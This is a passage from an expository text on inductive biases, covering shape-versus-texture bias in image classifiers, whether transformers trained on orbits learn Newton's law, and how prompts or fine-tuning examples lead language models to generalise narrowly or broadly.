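Cacioli obtained a more informative result with a version of the text in which some categories had a constant shape and others a constant texture, and the sentence form indicated which. On the texture categories, models scored 98% to 100% when the test kept the sentence form, but only 14% to 24% when it gave the noun alone, so they evidently relied on the wording around the noun. Cacioli notes that a general tendency to predict shape words could also explain the low scores, and that such repetitive sentences may have encouraged this reliance on wording.

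Cacioli contrasts these models with a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained in 2023 on many small artificial languages in succession. That transformer did acquire some human-like biases, including the assumption that a new word refers to a new thing. Its training resembles drawing from many bags, because each new language is another chance to learn what languages have in common. In Cacioli's main text, however, each noun kept the same shape, so a model could predict the shape word by memorising which one went with each noun.

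## Photographs: whether image classifiers go by shape or texture

The photograph classifier that Ritter and colleagues tested relied more on shape than on colour, but it may still have used texture, such as fur, bark or woven cloth. An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so classifying by outline and classifying by fur give the same answer on nearly every training photograph and on most of the new photographs researchers use for testing.

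Texture alone is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) gives results for BagNets, networks that combine evidence from small patches and can't use the relations between distant parts of an image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of a cat, a BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of photographs. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 that takes in the whole image, reached 92.9%.

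### A cat with elephant skin

To separate the two concepts, Geirhos and colleagues made images with the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started from 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures, in 16 categories. By "texture" they meant a pattern with the same statistics throughout a region, so a wall of bottles counted as a texture, though a single bottle was an object. They combined the images into 1,280 conflict images by style transfer, which adjusts a picture until its layout matches one image and its mix of small visual features matches another.

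They tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. All four had classified the original objects and textures correctly. People saw each conflict image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and then picked one of the 16 categories. They told people that there was no right answer and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions.

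People chose the shape category 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. These figures leave out every answer that matched neither category. If S is the number of shape answers and T the number of texture answers, the score is

shape bias = S/(S + T).

The shape bias measure can leave out many of a model's answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested ResNet-50 on images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. It gave the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias was 19.5%, which is the share of shape answers among those two groups and excludes the other 40% of the images.

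Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet training photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images chose shape 81% of the time. The team made the test images with a different style-transfer method, so the network can't have succeeded just by learning the quirks of one method.

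The BagNet with 9-pixel patches got only 10.0% on the stylised images, which confirms that small patches were no longer enough. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images got 79.0% on them and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which it had never trained on. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs got only 16.4% on stylised images. The architecture can therefore represent a concept that works on both kinds of image, but training on ordinary photographs did not lead to it.

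### Crops, blur and unused information

Hermann and colleagues tried to find what in ordinary training makes networks favour texture. They first trained networks to classify either the shape or the texture in images where the two conflicted. In one set, each image showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter, and the networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. So the architecture does not make shape especially hard to learn.

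The way programmers prepare the photographs mattered most. Standard training uses random crops, some covering as little as 8% of the photograph. A crop that small may contain plenty of an animal's fur but none of its outline, which makes texture the more reliable cue and probably the more available one. When the researchers used centre crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a separate series with random crops, they added colour distortion, blur and noise, made the smallest crops larger, and trained for longer. Shape bias reached 62.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

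The training task had a smaller effect. SimCLR trains a network without labels to match two altered versions of the same photograph. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. But a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations explain SimCLR's higher shape bias. Architecture also had a small effect. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets the network weigh different positions according to their content, left shape bias about the same, at 20.2% compared with 23.2%.

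Even the networks that classified images by texture held a good deal of information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted a simple linear classifier to their internal activity. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape category of 77.9% of the conflict images and the texture category of 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. AlexNet's own answers matched the shape only 19.3% of the time. The linear classifier had an advantage because it was trained on conflict images with shape labels, and AlexNet was not. Still, the result shows that the shape information was available and that ordinary training did little to make the network use it.

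### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenged the view, widely accepted by then, that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, and found three faults in the conflict test.

The first objection is that the "textures" contain more than texture. An image with the texture of a chair may also include recognisable parts of a chair and a chair's typical colours. A network that labels the image "chair" may be responding to those.

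They also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background. Suppose a network adds up evidence from 49 regions of an image. A cat's outline runs through 16 of them, and each of those regions adds two points for "cat". Elephant skin fills all 49, and each adds one point for "elephant". Elephant wins by 49 to 32, although the outline counts for twice as much per region. If the skin covered only the cat's body, say 25 regions, cat would win by 32 to 25.

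Their last objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of a typical member of each category, so someone unsure what to answer might have matched one outline to another.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They took 800 ImageNet photographs in the same 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from a list of category names.

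The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
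| EfficientNet, a compact CNN | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Swin, a transformer | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that the architecture doesn't fix this dependence, since better training raised the same ResNet-50 from 28% to 62%. The first conclusion fits an earlier one in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, that such networks register short pieces of edge and how neighbouring pieces relate, but not how all the pieces fit together.

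The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the alterations were not equally strong. At nearly the same settings, Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half the texture might keep much less with none. Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge that shuffling creates false edges where the squares meet, and that some modern training blanks out parts of images, which may have made the newer networks less sensitive to such damage.

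Comparing people and networks within a column is safer, since both were given the same images. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%. So that network depended on texture much more than people do, even if it depended more on local shape. The evidence supports the claim that texture is not the main thing an ordinary CNN needs to classify ordinary photographs, which is narrower than the claim in the title.

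Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image. Reducing texture lowered performance much more on aerial and satellite photographs, where a class may be "field" or "residential area", than on everyday photographs. On most of the medical collections, removing colour lowered performance the most. The same architecture relied on different cues because the cues that identified the classes differed between kinds of image.

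### Preference under conflict and reliance on natural images

The two tests can give different results for the same network without either being wrong. Suppose the stronger signal in the earlier two-feature model is texture instead of colour. After training from zero, shape contributes 0.1z to the output and texture contributes 0.9z, so the output always follows texture when the two conflict. But removing texture leaves 0.1z and removing shape leaves 0.9z, and both have the right sign. If we checked only the sign after removing each cue, we would conclude that the model relies on neither.

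Conversely, a network might classify cats by outline whenever it can, and use fur texture only when the outline doesn't help, as with a cat curled up in a ball. It would choose shape when a clear outline conflicted with the texture, but smoothing away the fur would still make it less accurate on curled-up cats.

To find out whether a classifier goes by shape or texture when the two conflict, we have to test it on images where they indicate different categories. Removing one of the cues only shows how well the classifier works without it, which is useful for predicting how it will handle, for instance, blurred photographs.

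Images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another are a fair test of preference only if people can recognize both, and often they can't. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in such images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. Some people in the original experiment may therefore have chosen the shape because they couldn't tell what the texture was, which makes the 95.9% figure a weaker measure of preference.

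Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias score. A network that classifies 8% of images by shape and 2% by texture gets the same 80% shape bias as one that classifies 80% by shape and 20% by texture. A rising score may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at recognizing texture.

The replacement dataset has 6,000 images in 20 categories. People recognise ten of these, such as clocks, mainly by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries, mainly by texture. Each image presents one cue cleanly, and the score depends on how high the right label ranks among all the network's labels. By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 scores almost equally on shape and texture, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images.

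The new images are much easier to recognise, and scoring the two cues separately is an improvement. But the network never has to choose between the cues within an image, so a share of 0.49 shows that it finds these clocks about as easy as these strawberries, not that it has no preference. A different selection of categories could move the figure either way. Kim and colleagues also validate their test partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage the use of shape raise the score, which assumes that those methods work.

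### The same unfamiliar objects for people and networks

People and networks have had very different experience before they classify a photograph of a cat. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, reduced this difference by teaching both to sort objects that neither had seen before. Each object was a figure made of segments, and each segment was a group of coloured patches. The objects belonged to five categories, which could be identified either by the figure's shape or by a second feature. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

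The tests after training used some objects with the shape of one category and the second feature of another, and some with only one of the two features. When the second feature was one patch, one segment or patch size, people went by shape. They scored 20% to 24% when shape was missing, about the 20% expected from guessing, so they had learned nothing useful about the second feature. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet favoured the second feature in every experiment.

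The researchers then made shape less useful by scattering the segments of a fifth of the training objects, which left those objects with no coherent shape. The second feature still identified every object, and the network now relied on it almost entirely. People in the same three experiments kept using shape, and again scored at chance without it. They had little reason to change, since someone who used shape and guessed on the scattered objects would be right 84% of the time (80% plus a fifth of the remaining 20%).

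The results for colour were different. When the colour of the whole figure identified the category as well as shape did, 12 of 25 people used shape and 13 used colour. When colour was the better guide, only 7 of 25 used shape. An easy feature of the whole object can therefore compete with people's preference for shape.

Malhotra and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 first trained on the stylised images of Geirhos and colleagues. This training made it use shape more, but it still switched to the second feature when that feature was more predictive, even when the researchers froze all but the last of its 50 layers. Stylised training had made shape easy to extract, but had not given the network a lasting bias towards defining categories by shape. The earlier linear classifiers could already extract shape from ordinary networks.

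A further experiment suggests that preference doesn't fully explain people's behaviour either. When the figures had no coherent shape, people learned the colour of the whole figure almost perfectly (99%) and patch size moderately well (52%), but stayed at chance on the colour of one segment and the position of one patch. The network learned all four. Results were not clearly different for another group who were told what to look for, saw each object for three seconds instead of one, and were offered a larger bonus. Malhotra and colleagues think the task requires people to hold too much in mind, since they must compare several colours or positions with those of earlier objects. Such a limit acts almost like a hard bias, because the learner never takes in the evidence for the other concept.

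These experiments equalise experience with the objects, but the adults had also spent decades in a world where shape is a good guide to what things are, while the network had trained on one collection of pictures. So the results show that people's bias survives a change of circumstances that the network's does not, but they don't settle whether this is because of how people are built or how long they have been learning.

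### Vision transformers and models trained with language

Most of the networks discussed so far are CNNs trained on labelled photographs. Many newer systems are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to pass information between any two patches. Some, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learn by matching images to captions. DINOv2 learns from images alone, without labels. In the table above, CLIP came closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet was marginally closer. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on small conflict images, the classifier shifted markedly from texture towards shape when language guided its training.

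Shuffling squares is not a strict enough test of whether these models recognise the whole shape or just more of its parts, because a single large square may show a cat's entire face. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal or object in one arrangement and a different one in another, for instance a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures use the same pieces, so a model can tell them apart only by the arrangement. A model scores a point only if it gets both pictures right, which would happen about once in 81 tries if it guessed among the nine categories.

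Among 86 models, DINOv2 models and models trained with captions did best, scoring close to people. A SigLIP transformer scored 78%, while a transformer of the same size trained on labels scored 24%, though the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. ResNet-50 scored 17%. This suggests that the difference comes from the training rather than the transformer design. In one DINOv2 model, restricting each patch's attention to its near neighbours sharply lowered the score when done in the middle layers. Blocking attention to the near neighbours instead had little effect, so the model was using relations between distant patches.

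Training on stylised images made networks classify by shape much more often in the conflict test, but it made little or no difference to the anagram score. A network can evidently come to rely less on texture without getting better at recognising how parts fit together.

### Shape choices and human errors

If a network classified objects as people do, it should also find the same images hard. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often a person and a model are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

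κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Suppose each is right on 80% of images. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they in fact agree on 78%, κ is 0.10/0.32, or about 0.31.

Imagen, an image generator that researchers turned into a classifier in 2023, had a shape bias of 99%, slightly higher than people's, and an error consistency of 0.31. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) compare it with a large open version of CLIP, which had a shape bias of only 60% but an error consistency nearly as high, at 0.28.

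Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Some researchers had thought Imagen was more human-like because it had learned to generate images. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images for CLIP, without retraining it, its shape bias rose and its error consistency reached 0.37, well above Imagen's. The human eye and early visual processing also filter out fine detail, especially when people see an image for only a fifth of a second, as they did here. The most effective blur roughly matched that filter. With still more blur, shape bias kept rising while error consistency fell. Removing texture can therefore be enough to make a model's shape choices more human-like, even when its errors become less so.

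Silhouettes have no texture, so they allow models and people to be compared on shape alone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, and the models included commercial ones that answer questions about images. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten people who had done the same task. Only four of those 34 matched the error consistency that people have with one another. All four were commercial models, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of that level. SigLIP, from the family that did well on the anagrams, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors. CLIP was about as accurate as people and came close to their pattern of errors.

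The people saw each silhouette only briefly, which partly explains their lower accuracy. High accuracy also leaves few errors to compare with people's. A model that is right on 95% of 80 silhouettes makes only four errors, so how closely it seems to match people can change if one or two of those errors fall on different silhouettes.

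## Planetary orbits: a model that predicts the path without learning the force

A picture of a cat with elephant skin can show whether a classifier goes by shape or texture, but no planetary orbit can separate the two best-known accounts of how planets move. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. One can therefore predict a planet's path by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing it. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet towards the Sun,

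F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With this law, one can predict the path from the planet's present position and velocity, without its earlier history.

### Two ways to reach the same position

Suppose a planet circles a star at distance r = 1, in units that make its acceleration towards the star 1/r². We record its position every 0.2 units of time, and the last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Kepler's method fits a circle to the past positions and predicts that the planet will move another 0.2 along it, to (0.980, 0.199).

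Newton's method first assumes that the planet repeats its last step, then adds the effect of the star's pull:

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Repeating the last step would take the planet to (1.020, 0.199). Its acceleration at (1, 0) is (−1, 0), which shifts that position by (−0.04, 0), so the planet also ends at (0.980, 0.199). The formula is approximate, but its results get arbitrarily close to the true orbit as the steps get shorter.

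For a single planet and star, Newton's method and Kepler's compute the same function, so a network trained only to predict positions can get the same score with either. Newton's method calculates the force at every step, while Kepler's continues the ellipse without it. A network that used Newton's method should therefore quickly learn a new task that depends on the force, while one that used Kepler's would have more to learn. Testing the network on such a task can help show which method it uses, which testing it on another orbit would not.

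### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a general test of this kind, called an inductive bias probe. The tester must first propose a "state", the facts that are supposed to determine what happens next. In Newton's account of an orbit, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

The tester then creates many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, for instance by giving each state a 0 or a 1 at random. The tester trains a separate copy of the pretrained network further on each dataset (fine-tuning), then runs all the copies on the same new inputs. The probe checks whether the copies give the same output for inputs in the same state and different outputs for inputs in different states. It doesn't check whether the outputs are correct, because the labels are arbitrary and a new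 input may have no single correct output.

Let φ(x) be the state of input x, and m_D(x) the answer from the copy trained on dataset D. The two measures are

R-IB = P(m_D(xᵢ) = m_D(xⱼ) | φ(xᵢ) = φ(xⱼ))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(xᵢ) = m_D(xⱼ) | φ(xᵢ) ≠ φ(xⱼ)),

where the probabilities are over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how far the network respects state, and D-IB how far it distinguishes states.

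In one of their test problems, an object moves along a line. Vafa compares this to a frog on a row of lily pads in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* The frog calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it goes. The input is the sequence of calls, and the state is the pad where the frog ends up. Suppose the row has five pads and the frog starts on the first. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end on pad 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both end on pad 3. The table shows how three imaginary networks might answer for these four sequences, in that order.

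| Labels for pads 2 and 3 | Goes by the pad | Goes by the last call | Goes by the legal next moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 0, 0 0 | 0 0, 0 0 | 0 0, 0 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 0, 1 1 | 0 1, 0 1 | 0 0, 0 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 1, 0 0 | 1 0, 1 0 | 1 1, 1 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 1, 1 1 | 1 1, 1 1 | 1 1, 1 1 |
| R-IB | 8/8 = 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 | 8/8 = 1 |
| D-IB | 8/16 = 0.5 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 0/16 = 0 |

The last network always gives pads 2 and 3 the same answer, because the frog can move either way from both. It gets a perfect R-IB even though it doesn't distinguish the two pads, so the probe needs both measures. Even the first network has a D-IB of only 0.5, because random labels give the two pads the same value half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that a perfect network gets 1 on both measures and an uninformative one gets 0.

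The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of each network on 100 examples each. A transformer pretrained on the five-position problem always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. Networks did well when the line had only two positions, and their scores fell as the line got longer.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white tiles on a 64-square board. The input is the list of moves so far, and the state is the resulting board. After pretraining on games from a set of 20 million, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. Its probe scores were 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures, pretraining had not increased the network's tendency to generalise according to the state of the board.

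To find out what the networks relied on instead, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to output the whole board. Even when it got some squares wrong, the predicted board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. They then calculated D-IB for pairs of different boards. The transformer scored 0.46 when both boards allowed the same next moves and 0.63 when they didn't. The other four types of network also had more trouble telling boards apart when the legal moves were the same.

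Pretraining rewarded the networks only for predicting the next move, and the list of legal moves is enough for that. Two boards with the same legal moves may allow different moves later, but a transformer processes the whole game again at each turn, so it can compute the difference once it affects which moves are legal. This can't be the full explanation, because recurrent networks, which have to carry a summary of the game from move to move, showed the same tendency.

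Pretraining may still have taught the transformer something about boards, despite the low scores. When the new task was to say which colour had more tiles, the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores generally did better on such tasks, but here the pretrained transformer did better despite its worse probe scores.

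### Forces on simulated planets

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, ignoring the weak pull between planets. They recorded each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions, spaced either a week or six months apart. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own symbol, like a word. A transformer with 109 million weights then learned to predict the next position. On new systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that each planet stayed where it was.

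When they applied a version of the probe for continuous states, the copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones. To test directly whether the network had learned the force, they fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which made the masses irrelevant. The correct force was then an arrow pointing at the Sun, with a length inversely proportional to the square of the distance, but the network predicted these arrows poorly.

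Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force across about 10,000 systems. To see what law it had learned, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions each and got five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, they gave the true state to a simple learner that predicts from the two most similar labelled examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from that learner's predictions in all five samples.

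They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each galaxy. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. It seems more likely that the network's predictions follow no short formula, so the search would return a different bad fit each time. The predictions don't follow Newton's law under either explanation.

The check isn't entirely fair, because the simple learner received the masses and the transformer received only positions. A planet much lighter than its star hardly moves the star, so almost nothing about the planet's mass can be inferred from its path. The force is proportional to that mass, so even someone who knew Newton's law couldn't calculate the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding two labelled points from each test orbit to the training data. They addressed it better in a further experiment,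 where they pretrained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies then move noticeably, so both masses can in principle be inferred from their positions. The search still returned an incorrect formula, m₁/exp(r).

Three general-purpose language models from 2025 were also tested: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor, even though "a constant divided by r²" would have fitted every value, since the masses don't change within an orbit.

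### Continuous positions, noise and a short window

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a different result by changing three general features of the training. The first was the use of bins to represent coordinates. Each bin starts with a random embedding, so the network has to learn from data which bins are next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that in Vafa and colleagues' trained network, a linear readout (a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding) accounted for 86% of the variation in the coordinate (R² = 0.86). The recovered positions are so rough that a circular orbit breaks up into blurred clouds, and a network needs accurate distances to work out the force. Using fewer bins makes the positions more accurate, but Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

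When a network represents positions as ordinary numbers, small errors build up as it uses its own predictions to make further ones, and the predicted planet may fall into the star or fly off. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, these networks predicted better than networks with bins at every amount of training data tested. Without noise, they could do worse than networks with bins when there was a lot of data, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

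The third change was to the attention window, the number of past positions the network can use. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different windows and tested whether linear readouts of their internal activity could recover quantities describing the force and quantities describing the ellipse, including the lengths of its axes.

| Attention window | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
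| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

As the window grew, the readouts steadily improved for the ellipse and worsened for the force. Liu and colleagues conclude that a long window leads to Kepler's solution and a short one to Newton's. Networks with long windows also predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise having less effect on a curve fitted to many points than on a calculation from two.

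Kepler's solution is still possible with the short window. All the planets in this experiment orbit a star with the same pull, so two exact positions are enough to determine the whole ellipse. Noise makes this harder. The window seems to act as a soft bias that makes the force easier to use than the ellipse.

### Whether the short window gives away the answer

Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because Newton's equation needs only the current and previous positions, so to that extent they used the answer to design the test. But limiting the window gives the network no information about gravity or how it weakens with distance, so the network still had to learn those from the orbits. It is also reasonable to assume that the near future depends on the recent past for many things besides planets.

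A bigger problem is that someone who didn't already know Newton's law would have had no reason to choose the short window of two positions. Researchers usually choose the network that predicts new data best, which favours the long window. A reason to choose the short one has to come from a belief about physics or from some task other than predicting orbits.

The choice also depends on the simplified data. Vafa and colleagues' stars varied tenfold in mass, and it takes at least three positions to measure a planet's acceleration and so how strongly its star pulls. A window of two would therefore have been too short for the original experiment.

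Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, accepts that several solutions may work equally well when the only task is predicting planets. Liu suggests training on more varied data, including chaotic systems. Newton's laws still apply to chaotic motion, but continuing an ellipse fails, so this data would distinguish between the two solutions where single orbits can't. Liu also suggests letting some parts of the network attend only to the recent past, but advises against strictly limiting the whole window because tasks such as generating video need a long memory. This second suggestion still relies on the designer knowing that forces are local in time.

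### Reading out the force and learning to predict it

Vafa and colleagues tested what a network learns when it trains on a new task, while Liu and colleagues tested whether the force could be read out from a network's internal activity. A readout can succeed even if the network makes little use of the information, as with shape in AlexNet. The readouts therefore don't show whether Liu and colleagues' short-window network would learn to predict forces from a few examples.

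Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, compared both kinds of test on a transformer like the original one. A linear readout from one of its later layers predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 on 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict the force, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance but not of mass. Internò and colleagues argue that the network had learned about the force and that fine-tuning, which was meant to measure this knowledge, destroyed it. They partly blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

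This is good evidence that an ordinary transformer holds approximate information about the force, but weaker evidence that it learned Newton's law, because the formula they extracted from the readout was 1/r² plus a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass. Their objection to fine-tuning also seems to miss what Vafa and colleagues wanted to know, since measuring an inductive bias requires letting the network learn. If the network loses its information about distance while learning to predict a force that depends on distance, its bias towards Newton's law is weak, at least with that method and data. The complaint about narrow data applies to the solar-system experiment, but the stars in the larger experiment ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass.

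Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to improve force learning while keeping the bins and the long window. They expressed each planet's position relative to its star and added a training task in which the network predicts how its own internal activity will change as the planet moves. They then fine-tuned the network on 25 labelled forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the direction is exactly right. The average was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain transformer, which corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees instead of 70. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the modified network still did better, scoring 0.41 against 0.27. These force results come from a single pretraining run, and the directions were still far from correct. A different version,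 which used the relative motion of the planet and star to predict the next step, forecast ordinary orbits most accurately but was not the best at learning forces.

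## Fine-tuned language models: a narrow task or a broad trait

The networks that predicted planetary positions had seen only orbits before researchers fine-tuned them. A large language model learns from a wide range of text before it is given a particular task, so it has many more learned biases about new examples. A user can give the model examples without changing its weights by putting them in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. A developer can instead fine-tune the model on the examples, which changes the weights. Either way, the examples usually fit more than one task.

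### Sentiment or punctuation

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave ambiguous prompts to two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Each prompt contained 16 texts labelled 0 or 1. In one set, the texts labelled 1 were favourable film reviews and those labelled 0 were unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 reviews for which sentiment and topic implied different labels, such as favourable restaurant reviews. In other prompts, the labels could stand for sentiment or for the review's length, whether it contained words in capital letters, or whether it ended with an exclamation mark or a full stop.

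Both versions nearly always went by sentiment when the rival was punctuation. text-davinci-002, which had extra training in following instructions, did so on 99.1% of the test reviews, and the plain version, davinci, on 98.3%. When the rival was topic, text-davinci-002 still went by sentiment on 92.4% of the reviews, but davinci was much closer to even.

The researchers next tried three ways to make the models use the other feature. They added an instruction that named it, replaced half of the 16 examples with ones whose labels contradicted sentiment, or followed each example with a sentence that used the other feature to explain its label. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 then used that feature instead of sentiment.

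| Rival to sentiment | No help | Instruction | Contradicting examples | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 7.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 38.3% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Length | 1.4% | 18.9% | 23.9% | 57.4% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | about 15% | 2.0% | 49.5% |

A strong prior for sentiment can't fully explain the last row. Sentiment no longer fits the data once half the examples contradict it, yet the model still went by punctuation on only 2% of the reviews. Perhaps it could not easily pick out the final punctuation mark. Si and colleagues also suggest that models may use the examples in a prompt partly to recognise a task they already know, instead of working out the rule from the labels. The score with explanations was higher, at 49.5%, but guessing would also score about 50%, so this result doesn't show that the model had adopted the punctuation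 rule.

Earlier training clearly affected which feature the model used. In a harder task, the label could depend on whether one sentence logically followed from another or on a shallower feature, such as the kind of text or how many words the sentences shared. The plain version used the shallower feature 68% of the time, while text-davinci-002 used the logical relation 66% of the time. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's extra training may have included similar tasks. They ran these tests in January 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced both versions.

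### Bird names from the nineteenth century

In a December 2025 paper, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 requests to name a bird species, each paired with a name that people used in the nineteenth century but no longer use. Two concepts that fit these examples are "use old names for birds" and "answer as if it were the nineteenth century". Asking the model about anything else that has changed since then can show which one it learned.

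The model fine-tuned on bird names cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. When asked how many states the United States has, it answered 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889. Nothing in the training data mentioned inventions or states, so the model had learned something much broader than the bird names.

The same thing happened with other subjects. A model that learned to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia answered other questions as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model that learned to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Inside this model, features related to Israel in general became more active, but those related to Israeli food did not. The researchers repeated some of their experiments on several open models, so the effect isn't peculiar to GPT-4.1.

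### Prior and fit

Betley and colleagues explain the result by comparing the concepts on how well each fits the examples and how much weight the model gave it beforehand. Their nineteenth-century "persona" means any set of characters and habits based on the assumption that it is the nineteenth century, not necessarily one consistent character. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the explanation works.

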